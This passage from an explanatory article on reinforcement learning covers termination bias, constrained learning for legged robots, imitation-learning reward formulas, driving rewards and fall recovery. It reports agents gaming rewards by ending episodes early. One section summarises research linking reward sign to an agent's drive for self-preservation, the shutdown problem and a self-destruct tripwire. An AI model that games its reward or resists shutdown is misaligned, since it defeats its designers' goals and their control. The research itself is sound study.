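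An untrained robot breaks many of these limits, which creates a problem for the algorithm that Kim and colleagues started from. For each constraint, it adds a term proportional to log(d − J_C) to the objective, where J_C is the expected cost and d is the limit. This term falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, and is undefined beyond it. They therefore replace d with a temporary limit,

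max(d, J_C + αd),

where α sets a small margin. Suppose that d is 10, α is 0.1 and the current policy has a cost of 200. The temporary limit is then 201. If the next policy lowers the cost to 150, the limit drops to 151, and it continues to fall until it reaches 10. The robot always starts within its current limit but is under pressure to improve. The moving scale in CaT has a similar purpose.

Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, measured what a constraint can achieve. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on flat ground with its joints moving no faster than 6 radians per second. Plain PPO ignored the limit. P3O adds a penalty to PPO that applies only while the cost is above the limit. N-P3O, their own version, first rescales the reward and cost signals so that a weight of 1 gives them equal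 importance. These are some of their results:

| Method | Reward per episode | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.96 | 533 |
| P3O, penalty weight 1 | 25.23 | 62 |
| P3O, penalty weight 120 | 24.13 | 0.96 |
| N-P3O, penalty weight 1 | 24.13 | 0.49 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, first settings tried | 1.69 | 0.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, fifth settings tried | 23.68 | 0.99 |

N-P3O almost eliminated the violations and lost only about 3% of the reward. It worked on the first attempt, whereas P3O and PPO-Lagrangian each needed several. These results are good evidence that the limit can be enforced on this task with little loss of reward, but weaker evidence against an ordinary penalty, because the baseline had no penalty for joint speed. P3O with a fixed weight is close to a penalty method, and it needed a weight of 120 to bring violations below one per episode.

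A later version of the study, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), evaluated five constrained algorithms on four-legged robots. Other researchers have extended the approach to new constraints and types of robot. For example, *ECO* (2026) uses an energy constraint for humanoid walking.

Graded termination shares the advantage of physical limits with cost constraints. Chane-Sane and colleagues, whose CaT method outperformed N-P3O in their own tests, used it to teach a four-legged robot to crouch by adding one limit on the height of its body. They didn't have to set a cost budget.

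Constrained methods can also break their limits repeatedly before training ends. In OmniSafe's *Case Study*, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned the highest rewards, but their violations fluctuated considerably during training, especially PPO-Lagrangian's. P3O was steadier and earned slightly less. Violations during training do no harm in a simulator if the designer keeps a good final policy, but they could damage a robot that learns in the real world.

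If no violation is acceptable, a limit on average cost is not enough. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda et al., 2026) trains policies to keep pendulums and drones balanced while updating their controls as rarely as possible. Before each action, a safety layer predicts the next state. If the prediction crosses a safety threshold, the layer uses a conventional controller's action instead.

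One study compared a safety layer, which replaced every action predicted to cause a violation, with a Lagrangian method that only penalised those violations. On a drone that moves in a vertical plane, the Lagrangian method had a violation rate of 35% even at its best point in training, while the safety layer had no violations. With a different learning algorithm on a three-dimensional drone, the Lagrangian method had no violations either, so the result on the simpler drone doesn't show that every constrained method fails.

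The safety layer's mathematical guarantee also has limits, because it relies on a simplified model of motion near the balance point. It did not hold for the three-dimensional drone at the chosen control interval, so a designer who needs a guarantee has to check that it covers their machine.

### How an early ending hides costs

Combining termination with a cost budget can make a failing policy look safe, because an episode that ends early has less time to accumulate cost. Suppose a walker incurs a cost of 1 on each step that exceeds its torque limit, with a budget of 25 per episode, and a fall ends the episode. These are two possible policies:

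| | Falls early | Keeps walking |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before the episode ends | 50 | 1,000 |
| Share of steps over the torque limit | 20% | 3% |
| Total cost | 10 | 30 |
| Within the budget of 25? | Yes | No |

Only the policy that falls meets the budget, even though it exceeds the torque limit almost seven times as often per step.

The same error can enter the training target. Constrained methods usually estimate future cost in the same way as future reward, with the target

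y_C = c + γ(1 − f)V_C(s′),

where V_C is the expected future cost. The termination flag f removes the future cost after a fall along with the future reward. At γ = 0.99, the policy that keeps walking has an expected future cost of 0.03/(1 − 0.99) = 3, and a fall reduces it to zero. If the walker earns 1 per step, a fall also loses it 100 in reward. A Lagrangian method subtracts λ times the cost, so once λ rises above about 33, the walker does better to fall. Its recorded cost then drops below the budget, and the method starts to lower λ as though the problem were solved.

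The failed PPO-Lagrangian runs in Lee and colleagues' results show why cost figures need a second measure. Those robots had a reward of 1.69 and only 0.02 violations per episode, fewer than any robot that learned to walk well. A robot that fell almost immediately or hardly moved its legs could produce the same figures, so the low number of violations is not a sign of safe walking.

Haroon and colleagues handled a similar measurement problem well. They measured a pendulum's deviation from upright as the square root of its squared tilt summed over time. Their learned policy scored 0.605 over a full 50-second episode, which corresponds to a typical tilt of about 0.09 radians. A controller that failed after two seconds with a typical tilt of 0.3 radians would score 0.42, and would appear better only because its tilt was summed over less time.

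One of their comparison controllers did fail that quickly. It updated its controls at a fixed interval equal to the learned policy's average, and its average episode length ranged from 1.1 to 2.4 seconds across the three simpler systems. Haroon and colleagues left its tilt scores blank because they would not be meaningful, but their table still lists its average control interval. On the pendulum, that interval is 0.397 seconds, the same as the learned policy's, so a reader who looked only at that column would think the two controllers equally good.

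A designer can guard against this by reporting the cost per step and the episode length next to the total. Testing with termination switched off also helps, although a robot lying still on the ground may incur little cost in that test too.

For training, the designer can add a final cost when the robot fails. If the cost can't exceed 1 per step, a final cost of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99, is at least as large as any future cost the robot could avoid by falling. If the budget is undiscounted, the designer can instead add a cost of 1 for every step left before the time limit. The walker that falls after 50 steps would then have a total cost of 960 instead of 10.

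## When agents learn to end the episode early

A cost weight set too high can give an agent a higher return for falling than for walking, but an ordinary reward function can do the same. If an agent expects a return below r_e from continuing, training pushes it towards any behaviour that ends the episode. This termination-seeking is easy to miss because the usual training curve improves.

Suppose a walker's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort, and that its clumsy attempts average −0.4 per step. These invented figures show what a training log might contain:

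| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | 300 steps | 25 steps |
| Total reward per episode | −120 | −10 |
| Reward per step | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Episodes that end in a forward fall | 45% | 98% |

The total reward has risen by 110, but the constant reward per step shows that the walker moves no better than before. The growing share of forward falls is another sign, because an agent that gains from ending the episode settles on the quickest way to do it. The skateboarding robot showed the healthy pattern, in which the most common early failures became rarer as episodes grew longer.

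Shorter episodes are a good sign when reaching a goal also ends the episode, so the log should count successes separately from failures. A designer can also check the estimated values of states shortly before a failure. If they are below r_e, the agent has an incentive to fail. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests editing a suspicious run as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the returns of the original and edited runs. If the original has the higher return, the reward function encourages the behaviour.

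### When a formula sets the sign of the reward

A designer who writes a reward function by hand can see which terms are negative. In adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, the reward instead comes from a neural network called the discriminator, which is trained to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. For each state and action, it outputs D, the estimated probability that the step came from the expert. The agent gets more reward for steps with a higher D, so it learns to act more like the expert, while the discriminator keeps training on the agent's latest attempts.

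Researchers turn D into a reward in several ways, all of which rise with D but differ in sign:

| Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

D is a probability, so log D is never positive and −log(1 − D) is never negative, whatever the expert did. Most implementations give no reward after an episode ends, so with log D, any ending saves the agent from further negative rewards.

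Even a perfect imitator would have this incentive. If the agent's behavior is indistinguishable from the expert's, D is 0.5 on every step, and continuing forever at γ = 0.99 gives a return of −69. If the agent instead takes ten steps to fall over, and the discriminator assigns each step a 1% probability of having come from the expert, the return is −44. With the discriminator held fixed, falling is therefore better by 25.

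With −log(1 − D), the agent gets more reward by avoiding every ending, including success. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator starts the same way but returns once from state 2 to state 1 before going on to the goal.

The best possible discriminator gives D = 0.5 for the step from state 1 to state 2, which makes up half of each one's steps. It gives D = 2/3 for the step to the goal, which makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the imitator's. The step back gets D = 0, since the expert never takes it. With natural logarithms and γ = 0.99, the expert's path earns

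0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78,

and the detour earns

0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44.

The step back earns nothing, but it lets the imitator collect the reward for the following step twice. The direct path would yield a higher return only if the reward for going from state 1 to state 2 were less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal, and here it is 63%.

A biased reward formula can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 on every step and learned nothing from the expert. On the one-legged Hopper, whose episodes end when it falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, which was more than an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly scored.

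### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

Kostrikov and colleagues address this by having the discriminator score endings too. When the environment ends an episode, their program adds a step into an absorbing state and another from that state to itself. An extra number in the state is set to 1 to mark it as absorbing, and the rest of the state is set to zero. The program does the same to the expert's episodes, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert tends to end up in the absorbing state.

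If the absorbing state gives a learned reward r_a on every step, ending the episode is worth

γr_a / (1 − γ)

on top of the reward for the last step. This amount takes the place of r_e. Suppose the expert is a walker that never falls, and the discriminator gives the absorbing state D = 0.1. With the formula log D − log(1 − D), which their algorithm uses, r_a is −2.2, and a fall brings a penalty of about 218. If the expert instead ends each episode by reaching a target, D in the absorbing state might be 0.9 for an agent that seldom gets there, and ending would be worth about 218. The designer doesn't have to say which kind of task it is.

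Computing the infinite sum with this formula made training much less stable, so Kostrikov and colleagues instead learned the absorbing state's value through ordinary updates to the value function.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People wearing virtual-reality headsets provided the demonstrations. With −log(1 − D) and no learned reward for the absorbing state, the agent failed completely even with 600 demonstrations. With the proposed algorithm, it soon learned to imitate the demonstrations.

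Agents can learn to end episodes early even when the reward formula can take either sign. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), an earlier method, uses the reward log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the behaviour is the expert's, and gives no reward after the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that a discriminator can easily recognise an untrained agent, so D is low and nearly every reward is negative at first. The agent then often learns to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

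### The case for neutral rewards

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, nevertheless recommend that formula without a learned absorbing state. They call it neutral because its rewards can be positive or negative. They object to the absorbing state because every ending leads to the same one. If an expert always ends an episode by opening a red door, the discriminator learns to reward the absorbing state, which an agent can also reach by opening a blue door. The discriminator can still give a lower reward for opening the blue door, but only on that step, while the agent receives the absorbing state's reward on every step afterwards.

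They trained agents in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. GoToDoor has four doors, any of which ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode either way. In DistShift, both the goal and a pool of lava end it. These are the success rates over three training runs, with 20 test episodes each:

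| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69, no expert | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Agents with only positive rewards almost never finished a task, and their episodes ran to the time limit. A constant negative reward solved Empty without any demonstrations, because the only way to stop the penalties was to reach the goal. In GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues say, the same reward sent the agent to the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. (Their text reports a success rate of 25% there, although their table gives 38%.)

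The agent with a learned absorbing state opened the red door in 26% of episodes, about as often as by chance, which fits Jena and colleagues' objection. But it also fell short in DoorKey, where the episode can end in only one way, so there are no different endings to confuse. Part of the shortfall may come from their own version of the algorithm, which learns only from the current policy's experience, while the original reuses old data. A designer could also meet the objection by giving each kind of ending its own absorbing state.

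The advantage of neutral rewards over log D is modest. The gaps of 4 and 8 points in the two door tasks could easily be chance with 60 test episodes each, and the 12-point gap in DistShift is only somewhat more convincing. Episode lengths add some support, since agents trained with log D in GoToDoor finished sooner than those with neutral rewards but succeeded less often, as expected if they were seeking termination.

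Jena and colleagues also argue mathematically that neutral rewards remove both biases. They assume a discriminator that gives +R for each expert action and −R for any other, and show that the expert's path then has the highest return. By a similar calculation, positive rewards make looping better than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.62. But the argument only concerns the best policy. An agent early in training that picks the expert's action 40% of the time averages −0.2R per step, so it gains by ending the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues described this problem in AIRL. It matters most in tasks such as walking, which Jena and colleagues did not test.

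In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) use a discriminator that evaluates the whole episode. The agent receives a single reward at the end rather than one at each step, so a longer episode brings no extra reward. The agent ends the episode itself with a "Done" action, which the researchers also append to every demonstration. Their full method solved more than 99% of episodes in three grid-world tasks, but its success rates fell to between 16% and 64% without this way of ending episodes. Letting an agent end its own episodes can therefore work well if the reward depends on what it has done by then.

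### A pair of tests for termination bias

An imitation algorithm may do well on a walking task because it has learned from the expert or merely because it has received a hidden survival bonus. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair of tests that distinguish the two. Both tests have the same three states. From state 0, every action leads to state 1. From state 1, the agent can go back to state 0 or move to state 2, which ends the episode. If the agent never moves to state 2, the episode ends after ten steps.

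In EarlyTerm+ every state gives a reward of +1, so the best policy moves back and forth until time runs out. In EarlyTerm− every state gives −1, so the best policy ends the episode at the first opportunity. An imitation algorithm is given only demonstrations of the best policy and has to infer from them whether to prolong the episode or end it early.

Freire and colleagues trained each algorithm 15 times. For generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the best-known adversarial method, they compared three published implementations:

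| Algorithm | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, *imitation* library | Matches the expert | Worse than random |
| GAIL, Stable Baselines library | Matches the expert | Worse than random |
| GAIL, Justin Fu's code | Worse than random | Matches the expert |
| Learning from preferences | Anywhere from random to expert | Anywhere from random to expert |

The three versions of GAIL have rewards biased in opposite directions. Two versions favour staying alive, so a researcher who tested only on walking tasks might wrongly conclude that those two were better imitators.

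The preference-based method failed for another reason. It learns by comparing stretches of behaviour of equal length, and in these tasks all such stretches have the same total reward. The comparisons therefore provided no information, so the method kept its random initial reward function, and some runs matched the expert by luck.

The tests are open source and small enough to run before any serious training. An algorithm has to do well on both, since a fixed bias is enough to pass one. The tests also help check code that rescales rewards. For example, if a program subtracts the average reward, every reward in both tasks becomes zero, and the reward no longer favors the right answer.

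### Driving rewards that favour a crash

With hand-written rewards, the balance between terms can also lead an agent to end the episode early. Hämäläinen and colleagues, whose pendulum learned to tip itself past the limit, think the literature underemphasises the danger of combining termination with negative rewards. They warn in particular about poorly balanced mixtures of positive and negative terms.

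Driving rewards are often such mixtures. Knox and colleagues examined ten published reward functions for automated driving and calculated what each would give for three trips: one that succeeds, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking place. Nearly everyone would rather the car stayed parked than crashed. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven ranked the crash higher. The first three functions in this table are among those seven, and the fourth is not:

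| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, from the original CARLA paper | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the CARLA example, the car earns 1 for every metre of progress and loses about 2 for a crash, so crashing halfway through a one-kilometre trip gives an undiscounted return of about 500. The car has no incentive to end the episode early, because a crash forfeits the reward for the rest of the trip. But the crash penalty is far too small, so driving and then crashing still scores much higher than not driving.

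The function with the motion planner does give a car a reason to end the episode. On Knox and colleagues' assumptions, each second of standing still brings a reward of about −10. A collision ends the episode with a reward of −50, running a red light ends it with −10, and entering the wrong lane ends it with −1. An agent that can't yet make progress would therefore do best to enter the wrong lane as soon as possible.

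The intersection function is one of the two that ranked the trips correctly. A car that waits until the time limit loses 1 in total, while one that collides loses 10, so crashing never reduces its loss. The same is true of the other function, for driving among pedestrians, where a car loses at most 120 by waiting and at least 500 by colliding.

Both reward functions still favour driving even when the risk of a crash is high. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would earn it more reward. Under the stricter function, it could crash about once every kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the crash rate they estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

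Knox and colleagues analysed the reward functions mathematically and didn't train agents to see whether any would crash deliberately. An agent may never find the behaviour its reward favours. Readers usually can't check the calculations from the papers alone, because only one of the ten fully stated its reward function, discount factor, termination rules and time step. Knox and colleagues had to ask the authors for the missing details.

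### Choosing a remedy

Designers have several ways to stop an ending from paying. Suppose an untrained robot averages −0.5 per step, a trained one earns 1.5 on every step, γ is 0.99 and there is no time limit. Ending the episode then has these effects:

| Remedy | Untrained robot | Trained robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gains 50 | Loses 150 |
| Survival bonus of 0.6 per step | Loses 10 | Loses 210 |
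| Termination reward of −60 | Loses 10 | Loses 210 |
| Negative totals raised to zero | Little or no effect | Loses 150 |

The bonus and the termination reward have the same effect here, because 0.6 per step forever is worth 60. When reaching a goal also ends the episode, the termination reward is the better choice, because the designer can attach it to failures alone. A bonus would also discourage the agent from reaching the goal.

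For walking, where no ending is good, a survival bonus is simpler and gives the agent feedback on every step. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) combines penalties for effort and jerky footsteps with a bonus of 1 per step. The stated aim of the bonus is to make the robot prioritize survival over following commands on difficult terrain.

Clipping, which raises negative reward totals to zero, needs no tuning. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*, the settings page of a robot-training library, lists an option to use only positive rewards, on by default. With clipping, an untrained robot can't gain by falling. The drawback is that clipping removes the differences between negative totals. If a robot earns 0.3 for its task and loses 0.5 in penalties, its clipped reward is zero, and cutting the penalties to 0.4 changes nothing. Clipping also gives an untrained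 robot little incentive to stay upright, since an ending worth zero is no worse than a series of zeros. Designers should add any termination reward after clipping, or the clipping will erase it.

A larger termination penalty can make an agent too cautious to attempt the task. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), for instance, robots trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tended to stop in front of the obstacle. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as a car learns to drive. This lets the agent practice early on, but the penalty must still be large enough at each stage that the agent doesn't get a higher return by crashing than by continuing to drive.

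Turning early termination off completely removes the agent's incentive to end the episode early, but it fills the training data with fallen robots. This makes sense for robots that rarely fall or can easily recover. For others, it is usually better to correct the rewards and keep the failure condition.

### Death in the theory of general agents

The same arithmetic appears in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016), a study of AIXI, which is a mathematical model of an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment. AIXI considers every environment a program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

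The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability of death, after which the agent observes nothing and takes no action. If an agent assigns probability 0.5 to one observation, 0.3 to another and 0 to all others, it gives a probability of 0.2 to dying on that step.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* defines an agent's death as the point after which it receives no more observations or rewards, and proves that this is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of zero. An agent that maximises reward behaves the same way under either description, so it treats death as worth zero even though nobody has specified a reward for it. A training target likewise sets the value after termination to zero when the termination flag is 1.

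Their next results concern an agent that has a perfect model of its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, as long as another action has a value above zero. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Both proofs apply the preference rule with r_e = 0.

Moving the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns death from the worst outcome into the best, because death's reward stays at 0 while every other reward falls by 1. The same shift makes no difference to behaviour in the usual theory, where an agent's probabilities add up to 1. A designer can prevent the reversal by adding an explicit death state and choosing its reward.

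AIXI itself has to learn about its environment. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that each step carries a 10% risk of death or no risk, and the 10% risk is real. Each step it survives is slight evidence for the safe hypothesis, so after 20 steps its belief in the risk has fallen from 50% to about 11%. Only dying would be evidence of the risk, and a dead agent can't learn from it. Martin and colleagues prove that, along the path AIXI actually takes, its estimate of its risk of dying shrinks towards zero however dangerous that path is.

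AIXI may believe that actions it hasn't tried would kill it. An agent that never steps off a cliff gets no evidence that doing so is safe. A robot in training differs from AIXI because the program restarts it after every fall and its failures stay in the data.

Martin and colleagues conclude that changing the range of rewards changes an agent's drive to preserve itself. They relate this to the shutdown problem, the concern that an intelligent agent might resist being switched off because it would lose future reward. They tentatively propose using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. This tripwire relies on the agent's own incentives, so it doesn't need a stated condition that a clever agent might evade, as other tripwires do.

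The proposal's obvious weakness, which they acknowledge, is that an agent that seeks its own end is also a hazard. Designers would have to give it a relatively safe way to reach that end. The theorems don't cover what else the agent might damage on the way.

The theory also rests on strong idealisations. No computer can run AIXI, and the results on seeking and avoiding death assume perfect knowledge of the environment, perfect maximisation, rewards that all have the same sign, and an action that is certain to kill. With mixed rewards, whether the agent seeks death depends on the reward it expects from continuing, as it does for a walker. Martin and colleagues say it would be naive to expect every real agent to behave as the theory predicts.

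## When agents avoid too much or never learn to recover

A robot that gains nothing by failing can still learn a poor policy. It may avoid risks worth taking, be unable to get up after a fall, or avoid triggering the failure condition but never do its task. These faults have different causes, so fixing one may not fix another. For example, a larger reward for climbing might get a hesitant robot onto the stairs, but it won't teach the robot to get up if it falls.

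### When standing still pays better

Suppose a robot earns +1 per step for staying upright, with γ = 0.99 and no time limit, so standing still gives a discounted return of 100. It could also step across a gap, with a 5% chance of a fall that ends the episode. A 5% chance of losing 100 is an average loss of 5, so if the bonus for crossing is below 5, the best policy is never to try.

The exact threshold is slightly higher if the robot receives the bonus b only when it succeeds. Ignoring the time the crossing takes, an attempt is worth (1 − p)(V + b), where p is the chance of falling and V is the value of standing still. The bonus therefore has to exceed pV/(1 − p):

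| Chance of falling | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 5.3 | 53 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

A beginner that falls on half its attempts needs a bonus about 19 times as large as a practised robot that falls on 5% of them. A bonus of 20 would be more than enough for the practised robot, but the beginner earns more reward by staying away from the gap, so it never gets the practice. This may be why the robots in *Light-Loco-Parkour* stopped in front of stepping stones, and why some of Chane-Sane and colleagues' robots often failed to cross the stairs sideways.

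Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give the example of Alice, a video game player who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room. She will probably get a "game over", but she would lose only the time it takes to replay the opening. An agent whose future return drops to zero at "game over" would lose much more, which might make it too cautious to try.

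Burda and colleagues trained agents to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of deadly obstacles, with 24 rooms on its first level. The agents received a reward for reaching unfamiliar screens and, in the first experiment, none for the game's score. To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers trained one neural network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The prediction error is large for screens unlike those the agent has already seen.

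The game restarted after "game over" in both versions, but the return stopped there in one and continued into the next game in the other. The versions therefore differed only in whether dying removed future reward. The agents whose return continued found more rooms, and one of them found 21.

When Burda and colleagues added the game's score to the reward, the difference in rooms explored shrank and the average scores were similar. They let only the curiosity part of the return continue past "game over". If the score had continued too, an agent could have collected an easy reward near the start, died on purpose, and collected it again.

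A designer can apply the same split to a robot by ending only the task reward when it falls. The designer can also lower the survival bonus, raise the task reward, or start with narrow gaps so that the risk is small while the robot learns. *RLVP* recommends pairing each penalty with a reward for the corresponding good behaviour. That reward can only reinforce behaviour the agent already sometimes produces, which is another reason to start with easy versions of the task.

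An agent with little left to lose may take too many risks instead. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents with a budget that rises and falls with their rewards. The process ends when the budget reaches zero. In their example, the budget is a person's satisfaction with an AI assistant, which can respond in three ways:

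| Response | Change in satisfaction | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 |
| Give a very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 |

The moderate answer is best when satisfaction is high. But if satisfaction is 10 and only one round remains, the agent does better with the very detailed answer, because it can't lose more than 10. The very detailed answer earns 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 on average, compared with 8 for the moderate answer. A harsher penalty for the worst outcome wouldn't change the agent's choice, so the designer would have to raise the reward for the moderate answer.

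With many rounds left, the agent asks for more detail until satisfaction is high enough to survive a bad answer. The best policy stops using the very detailed answer once the number of rounds left passes a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200. By a rough calculation, raising satisfaction from 10 to above 20 by asking takes 11 rounds and gives up about 6 per round, or 66 in total. With 100 later rounds worth 7 each, a 5% risk of losing them is an expected loss of 35. With 200 rounds left, the expected loss is 70, so asking becomes the better choice.

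### Why a fallen robot stays down

A robot whose training episodes always end when it falls collects no data on getting up. After a real fall, its neural network still sends commands to the motors, but it has to extrapolate them from what it learned about walking. Early termination also limited which states the agents visited in Sun and colleagues' mazes.

A larger penalty for falling doesn't help the robot learn to recover, because it only affects what the robot does before the fall. If the penalty makes the robot more careful, its data may even include a narrower range of unstable postures.

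The walker that Reda and colleagues trained from nearly identical poses did badly in unfamiliar ones. HalfCheetah, which has no failure condition, did about as well with either kind of training: tested from the full range of joint angles, it scored 2,118 after training from similar poses and 2,002 after training from the full range. But HalfCheetah is also very stable, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference between it and the walker comes from early termination.

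Several systems from 2026 give the robot a limited time to recover instead of turning early termination off, which would fill the data with fallen robots. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, a robot that tilts past 63 degrees has a 1% chance of termination on each step, which gives it 100 steps on average to regain its balance.

### A random time to recover

If an episode ends with probability p on each step after a failure, it continues for an average of 1/p steps. At 50 steps per second, p = 0.02 gives the robot an average of one second before the episode ends. Unlike graded termination, this rule uses the same probability for every violation, however large.

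Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Stubborn*, chose p = 0.005 so that the average wait of 200 steps, or four seconds, would match the time a fallen robot needs to recover. But the chance that an episode lasts another 200 steps is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a robot that needs the full four seconds usually doesn't get them. To give it four seconds in 80% of cases, p would have to be about 0.001.

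The rule also rewards quick recovery. At p = 0.005, a robot that is back within its limits after 50 steps keeps 78% of its later reward on average, before discounting, while one that takes 200 steps keeps only 37%. With immediate termination, both would lose all their later reward, so a robot would gain nothing by learning to get up faster.

Ren and colleagues trained a single policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to follow recorded motions and recover from falls. An episode has a chance of ending when the height of the robot's base differs from the recording by more than 25 cm, or its orientation by more than 90 degrees. The reward has no special term for getting up, but a fallen robot can earn the full reward only by following the recording again, which usually means standing up first.

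*BeyondMimic* starts more episodes near the points in a motion where earlier ones failed, but when episodes end partly at random, where they end is a less reliable sign of which parts are difficult. Ren and colleagues therefore start more episodes where the average tracking error is high. This lowered the average joint error by only about 1%.

They tested recovery by giving the simulated robot 40 pushes of 5 metres per second during a dance, ten from each of four directions. The robot had 1,000 steps to return to within a set distance of the recording. They also tried a fixed window, in which an episode ended only after 200 consecutive steps outside the limits.

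| Termination rule in training | Recovered to within 15 cm | Recovered to within 25 cm |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilistic termination | 55% | 62.5% |
| Probability of 0.005 per step | 90% | 100% |
| Fixed window of 200 steps | 97.5% | 97.5% |

Both lenient rules clearly improved recovery. They differed from each other by one to three pushes out of 40, which could easily be chance. An earlier version of the paper reported higher success rates for the first two rules, but probabilistic termination was ahead in both versions.

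With the fixed window, the robot sometimes stood still while the recording moved through a difficult passage, then resumed with an easier one. A high recovery rate therefore doesn't show that the robot performed the whole dance. The window allowed up to 199 consecutive steps outside the limits without any risk of termination, whereas with p = 0.005, skipping a passage of 100 steps would carry a 39% chance of ending the episode.

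Ren and colleagues also measured how closely policies trained with different values of p followed the recordings:

| Probability per step | Average wait | Body position error | Joint angle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 steps | 52.5 mm | 0.117 rad |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 50.7 mm | 0.115 rad |
| 0.005 | 200 steps | 48.9 mm | 0.117 rad |
| 0 | No limit | 56.3 mm | 0.099 rad |

Extending the average wait from 20 to 200 steps did not visibly reduce accuracy. Removing the rule increased the position error by 15% compared with p = 0.005, but gave the lowest joint error. Ren and colleagues suspect that the policy trained without the rule favoured simple, stable movements over the difficult parts of the recordings. The comparison did not include immediate termination, so it doesn't measure the full loss of accuracy from leniency.

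On a large collection of recorded motions, *Stubborn* had a position error of 48.9 mm, compared with 62.7 mm for a tracker based on *BeyondMimic*. The two systems differ in more than their termination rules.

### A three-second allowance

*KungfuAthleteBot* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed window but applies it only when the robot seems to need to recover. Its policy, also for the Unitree G1, learns martial arts from videos of professional athletes. If the robot's shoulders are much higher or lower than in the recording, the program turns on extra rewards for recovering and allows up to 150 consecutive steps (three seconds) of bad tracking. One good step resets the count. At all other times, the first step of bad tracking ends the episode.

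Some episodes also begin with the robot on the ground. To create these starts, Lei and colleagues switched off the simulated motors and let the robot collapse under gravity with random friction. It landed on its front, back or side, sometimes with twisted limbs. The program randomly picks either one of these poses or a normal start from the recording.

They tested parts of the design on a five-minute tai chi recording, with episodes of up to 500 steps:

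| Training setup | Typical episode length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from falls, no tolerance | 1 step | Ends immediately |
| Starts from falls, three-second tolerance | About 150 steps | Never stands up |
| Full design without the height reward | 300–400 steps | Follows part of the motion but doesn't recover |
| Full design | 500 steps | Recovers and follows the motion |

The three-second tolerance alone was not enough, because the robot stayed down until the time ran out. The full design added the mixture of fallen and normal starts, and it also needed its rewards for height and body orientation. *Stubborn* achieved recovery without a recovery reward, but it differs in too many other ways to show whether such a reward is necessary.

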